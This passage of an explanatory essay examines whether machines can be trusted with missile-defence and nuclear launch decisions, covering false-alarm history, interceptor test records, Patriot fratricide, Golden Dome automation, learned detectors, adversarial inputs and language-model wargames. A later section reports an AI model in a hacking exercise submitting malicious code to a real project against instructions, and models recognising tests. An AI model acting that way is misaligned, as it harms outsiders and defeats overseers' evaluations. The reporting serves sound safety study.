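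The running example used ten alarms a year. With 98 a year, a machine would have to be about ten times as reliable to keep the 50-year risk of a false launch below 1 in 1,000, which allows roughly two false launches per ten million alarms. If it judged only the two or three serious cases a year, the limit would be about eight per million. The required reliability therefore depends on how many alarms somebody else screens out first.

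Faults in computers and communications equipment caused two of the four serious alarms, with no outside event. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that such faults might produce false information two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no record of them before June 1980. In 1985 testimony summarised in its *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Congress's auditor, GAO, reported that false events were still occurring after fixes that had cost more than $16 million by its count.

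### Why the record flatters the people

These cases are famous because people recognised that a machine was wrong, so a list of them will always make people look good. It leaves out the far more numerous times when software correctly discarded a harmless signal. The list is also incomplete. Borning notes that the American failures of 1979 and 1980 became public only because someone leaked them. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 for more than 30 years. Podvig found almost no documents on Soviet accidents and had to rely mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, though he is fairly confident that the worst cases are known.

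A more basic problem is that none of the cases involved a real attack, so someone who always answered "false alarm" without looking at the screen would have had a perfect record. They therefore provide evidence about false launches but almost none about missed attacks. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who were so good at spotting bad data could have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of it.

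The evidence is thin even on false launches. By the rule of three, 147 alarms without a launch show only that the chance of a launch per alarm was below about 2%. Sixty-five years of alarms at the same frequency would lower that limit only to about 5 in 10,000, far above what the example allows. Duty officers and generals dismissed the alarms. No president had to decide in any of the American cases, so these cases are not evidence of how a president would decide.

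It also helped that the officers were calm, or at least thought a surprise attack unlikely. Missile sensors cannot supply this starting probability, and in a crisis it can mislead people. Borning describes one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. One American general reportedly feared that the combined reports might trigger NATO's plan for a massive nuclear attack.

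People also start false alarms. The Soviet radar commander did so in 1978, though the machine was working properly. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. He later said he had mistaken a drill for the real thing. No sensor had detected a missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. Combat crews, who have seconds to decide and the authority to shoot, have sometimes fired on the wrong aircraft, as the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes did in 1988.

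These incidents don't give a failure rate for a modern system. Engineers have fixed the particular faults behind the false alarms of 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983, and NORAD's computers were already old in 1980. Other changes may have made false alarms more dangerous. Since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Moscow may therefore no longer intend to wait for explosions before retaliating, though Podvig suspects that its procedures have changed little. Borning also worried in 1987 about "data fusion", in which computers merge the reports of many sensors into a single picture. Officers caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 because they could compare NORAD's picture with data that had reached them by another route. They could not make that comparison if they received only the merged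 picture.

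## What do missile-defence tests and combat show?

Armed forces already let machines fire interceptors without a person approving each shot, so missile defence offers the best evidence on the results of delegation. Some comes from tests against targets that the testers launched themselves, and the rest comes from combat, where crews and computers had to identify the objects they detected.

On American warships, the Aegis system links radars, computers and missiles, and can run at several levels of automation. Officers write rules in advance that describe a threat by features such as speed, height and heading. At the lower levels, a sailor must approve the shot. At the highest, Aegis fires at whatever fits the rules unless someone stops it. Crews keep that level for attacks too fast or too large to handle one target at a time. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence,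 can search, track and fire by itself once the crew has set it to automatic. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes semi-autonomous and auto-fire modes for Patriot, a land-based system. In auto-fire, the battery may engage any active threat as soon as the operator brings the battery to "ready".

Pentagon policy is most lenient towards automatic weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises. Scharre's idea of damage potential, the harm that a failing system could do before a person can correct it, helps to explain why. A Phalanx gun has a short range, and its crew can switch it off after the first burst. Even so, during the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, which ships release to confuse radar, and hit the battleship USS Missouri. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese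 destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft that was towing its target. The aircraft's crew survived, and the gun did no further damage. A machine that wrongly launched a nuclear strike would do nearly all its damage before anyone could correct it.

### Twelve hits in twenty tests

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the American system for defending against intercontinental missiles. Its interceptors are in silos in Alaska and California, and each carries a kill vehicle that steers into a warhead in space and destroys it on impact.

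The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) reports 12 successes in 19 attempts since 1999, but lists only 11 hits and eight failures. The extra success probably comes from March 2019, when the agency fired two interceptors in one test. Adding a hit in December 2023 to the listed results makes 12 hits in 20 tests. Critics count slightly fewer, and Grego's *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (2014) gives eight hits in the first 17 tests, compared with the agency's nine.

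Twelve hits in 20 tests is 60%, but 20 tests are too few to estimate the true hit rate precisely. A system with a true rate of 36% would score 12 or more in 2.5% of such series, and one with a true rate of 81% would score 12 or fewer equally often, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. The early tests used prototypes, so it may be fairer to count only those since 2006, when the agency began testing interceptors in their operational configuration. Interceptors hit their targets in seven of those ten tests, including the last four, but the smaller sample widens the interval to between 35% and 93%.

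Commanders can fire several interceptors at one warhead in case some miss. If they fire four and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one hits is 83% at the low end of the 20-test interval and 99.9% at the high end. But failures may share a cause, and extra interceptors don't help if they all have the same fault. According to the agency's list, tests in July 2000, December 2002 and July 2013 all failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster.

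The other failures include a sensor that lost its cooling, a silo arm that did not retract and a software setting that stopped a launch. These faults concern whether an interceptor can leave its silo and hit something. All 20 tests had a real target in the sky, so nobody can calculate from them how often the system would fire at something harmless, which is the error that matters most when a machine decides alone. The closest the programme came to testing whether the system would hold fire was in May 2007, when the target malfunctioned and the interceptor stayed in its silo. The agency calls that a "no-test" and leaves it out of the score.

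Shorter-range systems have done better. THAAD, which intercepts missiles near the end of their flight, hit in all 16 attempts. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 17%. Aegis succeeded in 44 of 55 attempts. Supporters of automation can fairly cite at least two of the 11 failures, which operators caused. One mistake kept an interceptor from launching, and another sent one away from its target.

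### How realistic the tests were

In the first ten GMD tests, the interceptors flew from Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. The testers could not use the California radar that would guide the interceptors in a real attack, because it was over the horizon. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016) adds that the interceptors contained surrogate parts. Later tests were more realistic. In May 2017, an interceptor hit a target of intercontinental range for the first time. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* reported that the Missile Defense Agency's director, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, said the test had replicated a threat he was worried about.

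The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judges such claims. According to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal year 2025, GMD can defend the country against "a small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures if all its sensors are working. It also finds that the Missile Defense Agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new capability rather than to resemble an attack. Flight tests, ground tests and simulations have all included too little variety in decoys, jamming, debris and raid size.

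Simulation could in principle supply the missing variety, but DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for the previous year judged the existing models "not adequate to conduct operational assessments". Before testers rely on a model, an independent body should accredit it, to confirm that it is good enough for a particular use. In ground tests, over 90% of the models of American sensors and weapons were accredited, but the newer models of enemy missiles were not. Enemies were also developing missiles faster than the agency could model them. Forty years earlier, Parnas had objected to SDI partly because nobody would know how the enemy's warheads and decoys behaved.

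The models of debris also lacked accreditation. When an interceptor hits a warhead, the fragments spread out, and the radars have to find the next warhead among them. To check a model of this debris, testers must hit targets that carry realistic payloads, so simulation cannot replace live intercepts here. In November 2023, the Army nevertheless assessed a new radar in a three-day simulated air battle that used unaccredited models. DOT&E ruled the assessment inadequate because nobody could be sure that the results represented reality.

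The agency had been building a single digital simulation of the entire defence, but it removed the funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it the next year, although DOT&E wrote that nobody could fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. Live testing has gaps too. In June 2025, GMD received tracking data on a real target but only simulated the interception. THAAD last fired an interceptor in a flight test in fiscal 2019, and the next firing was not due until 2027. Its software kept changing in the meantime, so THAAD earned its perfect score partly with software it no longer runs.

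### Cutting the office that checks

In December 2024, DOT&E refused to approve the Missile Defense Agency's test plan because the plan lacked resources for future flight tests. The agency has since received money to replace one of its ageing test ships and part of the money for another.

In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the original posts were filled. Staffing had partly recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office's list of programmes to oversee shrank from 265 to 173. GAO's summary says the changes streamlined some processes, but staff told the auditors that they now covered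 more programmes, some in fields where they had no expertise. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months.

By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its public annual reports from its website, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) demanding their return. The Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. In mid-August, POGO, a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the site but not linked, and published copies.

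These cuts matter more for automated weapons than you would expect from the staff numbers alone. A miss in a live test is hard to hide, but only a specialist with access to the models can tell whether a simulated success rests on a bad assumption. The value of the evidence therefore depends more on people like those the office lost when more of it comes from simulation.

### A third of a second at Dhahran

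On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was guarding the area but never fired, because its software was searching the wrong part of the sky.

Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the computer cut the number off after 24 binary digits. Each count therefore lost about 0.000000095 of a second. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, so the error had grown to 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time. The radar detected the missile, but the software then checked the wrong place for it, found nothing and dropped the track.

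Patriot's designers had built it mainly to shoot down aircraft, and expected crews to move it often and run it for only hours at a time. An eight-hour test would have produced an error of less than 0.03 seconds, and the battery would probably have passed. Repeating the test would not have helped, because restarting the computer reset the clock. Israel had noticed the drift and warned the Americans two weeks before the attack. Programmers had already written a correction, but it reached Dhahran a day late.

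The defence system missed this attack, and the crew had little chance to stop it because their screens showed no missile. Keeping a person in control does not help if the software has already discarded the threat.

### Three airmen killed by Patriot

The Army used improved Patriots in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, a battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two. Scharre explains that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft should have exposed the mistake, but it failed. The battery was in semi-autonomous mode, so it fired only after a person approved the shot.

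The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the identification equipment had performed badly in many training exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed a problem the exercises had already exposed. British investigators also blamed the software's overly broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, and thought the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably broken down.

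After that, crews kept their Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, a battery detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, but the track was false, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the system to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, either not knowing or forgetting that the battery was in auto-fire mode. The battery immediately fired a missile, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not establish why the missile had homed in on that aircraft.

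How bad this record looks depends on the denominator. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among 60 batteries, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board thought the batteries had probably had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a target. If so, the error rate was at most about two in a million, roughly the rate allowed for a launch machine in the running example. Patriot's errors at that rate killed three people within two weeks, and a nuclear launch system that made as many judgements at the same rate would have started two wars.

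Holding fire can also lead to deaths. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes the drone that struck Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, in January 2024. It arrived while a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died.

### When the sensors were right

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship.

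Navy investigators recovered Aegis's recorded data, which showed that the aircraft had been climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had interpreted what they saw to fit the attack they expected.

The downing of Flight 655 is the most persuasive case for delegation in the record. A program that read the airliner's height directly from the radar would not have mistaken its climb for a descent. But it might still have fired, because the aircraft had taken off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, was approaching a ship in combat, and had not answered repeated warnings. The outcome would have depended on rules that people had to write in advance. A rule based on those facts would have led to the same mistake, while one that gave more weight to height and the civilian code would have spared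 the airliner.

### Iranian missiles since 2024

When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, two American destroyers fired Aegis interceptors at ballistic missiles in combat for the first time. Israel's military said that it and its allies had stopped about 99% of some 300 drones and missiles. More than half of those were slow drones, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the defences work against ballistic missiles. In the 12-day war of June 2025, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles, and the Israeli defence ministry put the success rate at 86%.

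With that many missiles, chance alone would move the rate by only about three percentage points either way, compared with more than 20 for GMD. The main uncertainty is in what the rate counts. Defenders usually ignore missiles heading for open ground and may fire several interceptors at each of the others, so 86% is not the success rate of a single interceptor. The figure also comes from a government describing its own performance in a war. DOT&E's public report gives no rates. It says that Patriot "showed some capability" when Iran fired at an American air base in Qatar, and that the office has no access to the Army's data on Patriot's performance in Ukraine.

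Even so, this combat record is far better evidence than the tests. The enemy chose the time, the number of missiles and the routes, and the defence still stopped most of them. The Missile Defense Agency has used data from real engagements to improve its software and identify features its tests should include. But these were shorter-range missiles with conventional warheads. Stopping 86% of those saves many lives, while the same rate against ten nuclear warheads would give only a 22% chance of stopping them all.

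### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole United States in January 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon plans to finish a first stage by 2028. This stage would combine existing systems to defend against attacks by smaller nuclear states and surprise attacks on American leaders. New technology would follow by 2035. Twelve companies developing space-based interceptors have passed initial ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

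Such a shield would have to track many more missiles than today's defences. Defense One (2025) obtained industry briefing slides that include an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". The Pentagon has since asked companies for software to merge radar, video and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores, preferably within two seconds. In its request, the Pentagon concedes that existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The alerts could go to an analyst for approval, to a supervisor or straight into an automated process.

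The Golden Dome programme had held its first two large tests by August 2026, including one in June at White Sands, New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's deputy head, said they were designed to check the software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, called one test a "bullseye hit" in remarks reported by Defense Daily, but would not give details. Tests need to show that data can travel from a sensor to an interceptor in time, but this is not evidence that the software will choose the right targets.

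In September 2026, Guetlein said the shield could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerated, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, has argued for going further, saying that the timelines leave no room for human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Her argument is strong for interceptors in orbit, because they can reach a missile only during the few minutes when its engines are burning. In a large attack, someone or something would have to match hundreds of missiles to interceptors within seconds.

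### Who moves the setting

Gopalaswamy and Dant want Golden Dome to succeed, but they point out that Guetlein's plan does not specify who would decide that the threat had accelerated, what the system would then be allowed to do on its own, or what would happen if an enemy learned how to trigger the change.

The warning sensors are the obvious source of evidence, but relying on them is dangerous. If a report of incoming missiles also switches the system to automatic, a false report both supplies the targets and removes the person who might have doubted them. A very similar failure killed the F/A-18 pilot in 2003, when a false missile track led the operator to change a setting, which caused the missile to fire. In November 1979, a sensor-driven switch would have reacted to 1,400 simulated missiles within a minute. Whether the shield then fired would have depended on whether its own radars also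 had to detect them.

It would be safer for a named commander to change the setting based on other evidence, such as intelligence that an enemy was preparing its forces. The automatic setting could expire after a few hours unless the commander renewed it, and could apply only to some regions or kinds of missile. But this would work badly against a surprise attack on the country's leaders, one of the threats that Golden Dome is supposed to counter first. Such an attack would come without visible preparation, so the shield would still be in its peacetime setting when the missiles were launched. The Pentagon would have to either accept some automation in peacetime or rely on people to approve shots within minutes.

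Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest Israel's civil-defence alerts as a model. A radar detection can set off sirens within seconds, without human approval, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and have practised them during thousands of real launches. The comparison shows the value of practice, but a false alarm only sends people to shelters.

Each setting would also need its own test record, because when people approve every shot, good results are partly due to their judgment. Peacetime operation could help to build that record. While people make the decisions, the software could log every shot it would have taken, and engineers could count how many were at satellite launches, debris or research rockets. That count would supply the figure missing from the GMD record, but it would not show how the automatic setting behaves in a large attack.

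### What a wrong interception could cost

The low threshold for firing an interceptor, about a 0.3% chance that the threat is real, was based on the assumption that a wrong shot would at worst destroy an airliner. That assumption is fair for a battery defending its own base, but it may not be for a shield that fires from orbit over other countries. A rocket carrying a satellite or a crew can look much like a missile in its first minutes of flight. If the shield destroyed a Chinese or Russian rocket, the government that launched it might see this as the start of a war.

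The interceptors could alarm Russia even if they hit nothing. Those in Alaska are large multistage rockets, and they might fly towards Russia to intercept missiles coming over the Arctic. In 1995, a single research rocket launched from Norway alarmed a Russian radar crew. A volley of interceptors fired at a false target during a crisis would look much more threatening.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wrong shot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 100 million people. The expected death toll from a wrong shot rises from 300 to about 100,300. If a correct shot still saves 100,000 lives, the threshold for firing rises from 0.3% to about 50%. The detector described earlier, whose peacetime reports of an attack were right only 9% of the time, met the threshold in the airliner case but would fall far short of this one. Even with the same software, a Patriot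 battery and an interceptor in orbit might therefore need very different evidence before either could fire on its own.

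## Do test results mean less for systems that learn?

Most of the software described so far follows rules that people wrote. In machine learning, engineers instead choose a model with many adjustable values, called parameters, and a training program changes those values until the model's answers match as many examples as possible. A radar programmer might write a rule that anything above a certain speed and height counts as a missile. A learned detector has no such rule, and whatever it uses to tell missiles from other objects is spread across its parameters.

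That leaves little to verify the system against, because the examples stand in for a written specification. Faults are also harder to trace. When Patriot's clock drifted, programmers could find the faulty calculation and correct it. A detector that misreads a radar echo has no faulty line of code to correct, so engineers usually add examples and train it again. Davidovic and Regan note in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* that such models can have billions of parameters and are often very hard for people to interpret.

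The statistics of testing are the same whether people wrote the software or a training program produced it. But when testers can read a program's rules, they can often work out how it will treat a case they never ran, whereas with a learned system they generally have to run the case.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a system receives in use differ from those it learned from. Davidovic and Regan give the example of an object-recognition model that works well in one climate or region but badly in another, for reasons nobody anticipated. They add that operators may find it hard to tell when conditions are outside the range a system can handle.

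Many classifiers have to choose from a fixed set of answers. If a detector has learned only "missile", "satellite launch" and "aircraft", it will label the rising moon as one of them, possibly with a high confidence score. Written rules can fail in the same way, as the Greenland radar's did in 1960, but someone who thought of the moon could have predicted that mistake by reading the rules.

Nuclear attack makes this worse, because there are no real attacks to learn from. Suppose engineers train a detector on thousands of recordings of real, harmless rocket launches and thousands of simulated attacks. Since only the attacks are simulated, the detector could get a perfect score by learning to recognise the simulator, perhaps from background noise that is slightly too regular. It would also pass a test on new recordings and simulations, because these have the same flaw. In service, it would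 dismiss a real attack, and it would report an attack if a simulated one leaked into the live system, as one did in November 1979.

Engineers who suspected this could simulate harmless launches too, then try the detector on real harmless launches to see whether it raises false alarms. Nobody can try it on a real attack to see whether it would miss one.

### Small changes chosen by an enemy

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to cause a mistake. Random testing is very unlikely to find such inputs. Suppose a detector reads an image of 10,000 pixels. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a learned weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a missile if the total is above zero.

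Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.02 typically shifts the total by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. An enemy who knows the weights can move each pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction raises the total. These changes all add up, so the total rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 2. That is a hundred times as much, though the change looks no bigger to the eye. If the total was −1, the enemy's change produces a false report of a missile, while testers could add random noise for years without seeing one.

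Real networks are more complicated, but small, well-chosen changes can fool many of them too. Fooling a warning satellite this way would be much harder than altering a computer file, because the enemy would have to create the pattern with real heat and light, and would need a copy of the detector or a good imitation. Missile defence is more exposed because the enemy builds the warheads and decoys, and so controls much of what the sensors measure. Testers can search for inputs that fool a detector and add them to its training examples, which makes it more resistant to the kinds they find.

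### Retraining and the old test record

All weapons software changes, but a correction to conventional software usually affects a few known functions, while retraining a learning system can alter every parameter. A detector retrained to ignore a new kind of solar glare might become worse at recognising missiles launched from submarines, and only further tests would reveal this. Davidovic and Regan point out that some systems keep learning while in use, so each update may in effect produce a new weapon.

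Simulated tests are easy to repeat, but the record from real service is harder to replace. If the launch machine had run beside human crews for decades, most of its few hundred judgements of real alarms would have come from versions no longer in use. Engineers could replay the recorded alarms to the newest version, but this would work as a test only if they had kept the recordings out of its training, and they would be tempted to train on such rare data.

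Each new version is also another chance for a serious flaw to get past the tests. Suppose engineers retrain the machine once a year, and each version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such a flaw. Over 50 years, the chance that at least one flawed version enters service is about 5%. The engineers could avoid this added risk by never retraining the machine, but it would become outdated as other countries built new missiles.

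### Language models in simulated crises

Most public experiments on learned systems and nuclear decisions use language models, the technology behind chatbots. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that nobody proposes letting these models make nuclear decisions. They could still summarise the intelligence or draft the options that reach the people who make those decisions.

In an early experiment in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models play invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some drifted into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. Payne reports that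 the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that the models' responses "can be" more aggressive. Both report that changes to the scenario affected the models' choices.

Payne's own experiment had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, without telling the opponent.

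The models reached these levels in the following shares of their games:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

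The most important result for testing is that GPT-5.2 played differently when it had a deadline. Without a time limit, it used tactical nuclear weapons in only one game in six and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight games and won six. Testers who ran only the open-ended games would have concluded that it was restrained, perhaps too restrained. A decision to retaliate on warning always comes with a deadline. Payne concedes that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

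Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested more models in a simpler way. Experts wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, about half of them on escalation, each with a fixed list of possible responses. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the leader's country and adding sentences about the stakes. They asked each of eight models every question five times, with the options in random order.

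In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and every model actually used them in less than 2%. But all five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions, a model gave a nuclear answer on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. The models gave nuclear answers 31% of the time when the leader was North Korean and 10% when the leader was American, a difference that may partly reflect real differences in policy.

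Some of the inconsistency comes from a setting the researchers used that adds randomness to the models' answers. Turning it down would make the answers more repeatable, but not necessarily better. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

### What a wargame can show

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, which give very different impressions of it. The highest rate of nuclear use that Jensen and colleagues' results would allow is 2% of turns. At that rate, GPT-5.2 would have had about a 20% chance of using nuclear weapons at least once in a game of 11 turns, the average length of Payne's games with a deadline, but it used them in eight games out of eight.

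The rules probably explain part of the difference. In Payne's game, the side that takes the more forceful action gains territory, and a big enough lead wins, so a model that plays to win will tend to escalate. A real leader may lose several cities even in a nuclear exchange that counts as a win. The models may also have been imitating the strategists and thrillers in their training data, as a person might when asked to play a reckless premier.

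Touchent (2026) reports in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that several models refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. In the game, two invented countries competed for a fictional resource, and the one with nuclear weapons could win by destroying the other. Jensen and colleagues report the main finding, that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, although the language should make no difference to whether a strike is justified.

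A wargame can thus show that a model is unreliable. If a deadline, a change of language or a second attempt can lead a previously restrained model to launch a nuclear strike, no government should trust its restraint. A good result is much weaker evidence that a model is reliable, because a real crisis would differ from the game in ways that could matter just as much. These experiments also don't establish that a model would do worse than a president. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, and people also take risks in games that they might not take in real life. The models in both experiments are already out of date, so the exact percentages matter less than how easily they changed.

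### When a model can tell a test from reality

A test is evidence of how a system will behave in real use only if it would behave the same way in both settings. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a hacking exercise to measure the skills of Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic. The model had to retrieve data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

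The model's written reasoning had described the project's maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation offline and added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When the notes also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. But when the researchers gave it the same notes and asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, so a test that only asked questions would have missed the attacks.

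The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated exercises of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, did so in none. But the newer models also noted that they might be in a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not say with confidence whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

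A system's ability to recognise tests could greatly weaken the evidence they provide. Suppose a learned launch machine passes 1.5 million simulated alarms, but can tell that 99.9% of them are simulated and might behave differently when it can. Only the other 1,500 trials show how it would treat an alarm it took to be real. By the rule of three, 1,500 passes put its false-launch rate below about 1 in 500, a limit a thousand times higher than the example allows. If more simulations of the same quality were run, only about 0.1% of them would add to this evidence.

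Bad results can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning included a statement that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It might have been more careful on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence in such cases, because models sometimes describe real situations as simulations too, as Mythos 5 did in July.

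The same mistake would be very dangerous in nuclear warning. Any nuclear attack a model had seen before would have been an exercise, a simulation or a story, so when real warnings arrived, it would have reason to assume they were another exercise. A model with launch authority might then ignore a real attack, or might launch on a false alarm because launching in an exercise harms nobody. All this evidence comes from hacking exercises, and much of it depends on what the models wrote about their own reasoning, which may not reflect why they acted as they did. The evidence is a reason to distrust good test results from a general-purpose model, but it does not measure how such a model would behave in a war.

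### A missile detector is not a chatbot

Supporters of learned systems can fairly reply that almost none of this applies to a narrow detector, so the wargames are poor evidence about missile detectors. Such a program turns sensor data into a label or a score. It has no opponent to bluff and does not reason about whether it is in an exercise. Engineers can normally set it up so that the same data always produce the same answer, and it needs so little computing that they can run it millions of times.

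The reply is weaker on the difference between tests and reality. The detector that learned to recognise its simulator would also have behaved well in tests and badly in service, without any reasoning. A warning system may also contain more kinds of AI than its users know. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns of "hidden AI" in military systems and recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose it. A language model that summarised political intelligence, for instance, could lead officers to believe that a crisis was under way. In the earlier example, that belief raised the estimated chance that a reported attack was real from 9% to 91%, with no change in the detector.

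A better argument for learned systems is that they can make fewer mistakes than people. A navy that rejects a detector because it is imperfect may be keeping a crew that is worse. On USS Vincennes, for example, the recorded radar data were more accurate than the crew's reading of them. Davidovic and Regan agree that testers should compare an AI weapon with the people or simpler machines that could do the same job. Testers can do this for aircraft and missiles when they know what each object was, but not for judging whether a nuclear attack is real, because nobody knows how often people would get that wrong.

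Software that makes fewer mistakes than human crews can also be more dangerous if every copy makes the same ones. Suppose three batteries protect a city, and any of them can stop an incoming missile. If each crew independently fails to recognise one missile in 100, all three fail on one in a million. If identical software replaces the crews and fails on one missile in 200, all three batteries fail on one in 200. The software misses half as many missiles as a single crew, but the city is 5,000 times as likely to go undefended. The real gap would be smaller, because crews with the same training would share some mistakes too. Sharing mistakes reduces the risk to airliners, because three independent crews have three separate chances to fire on one in error.

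### Testing throughout a system's life

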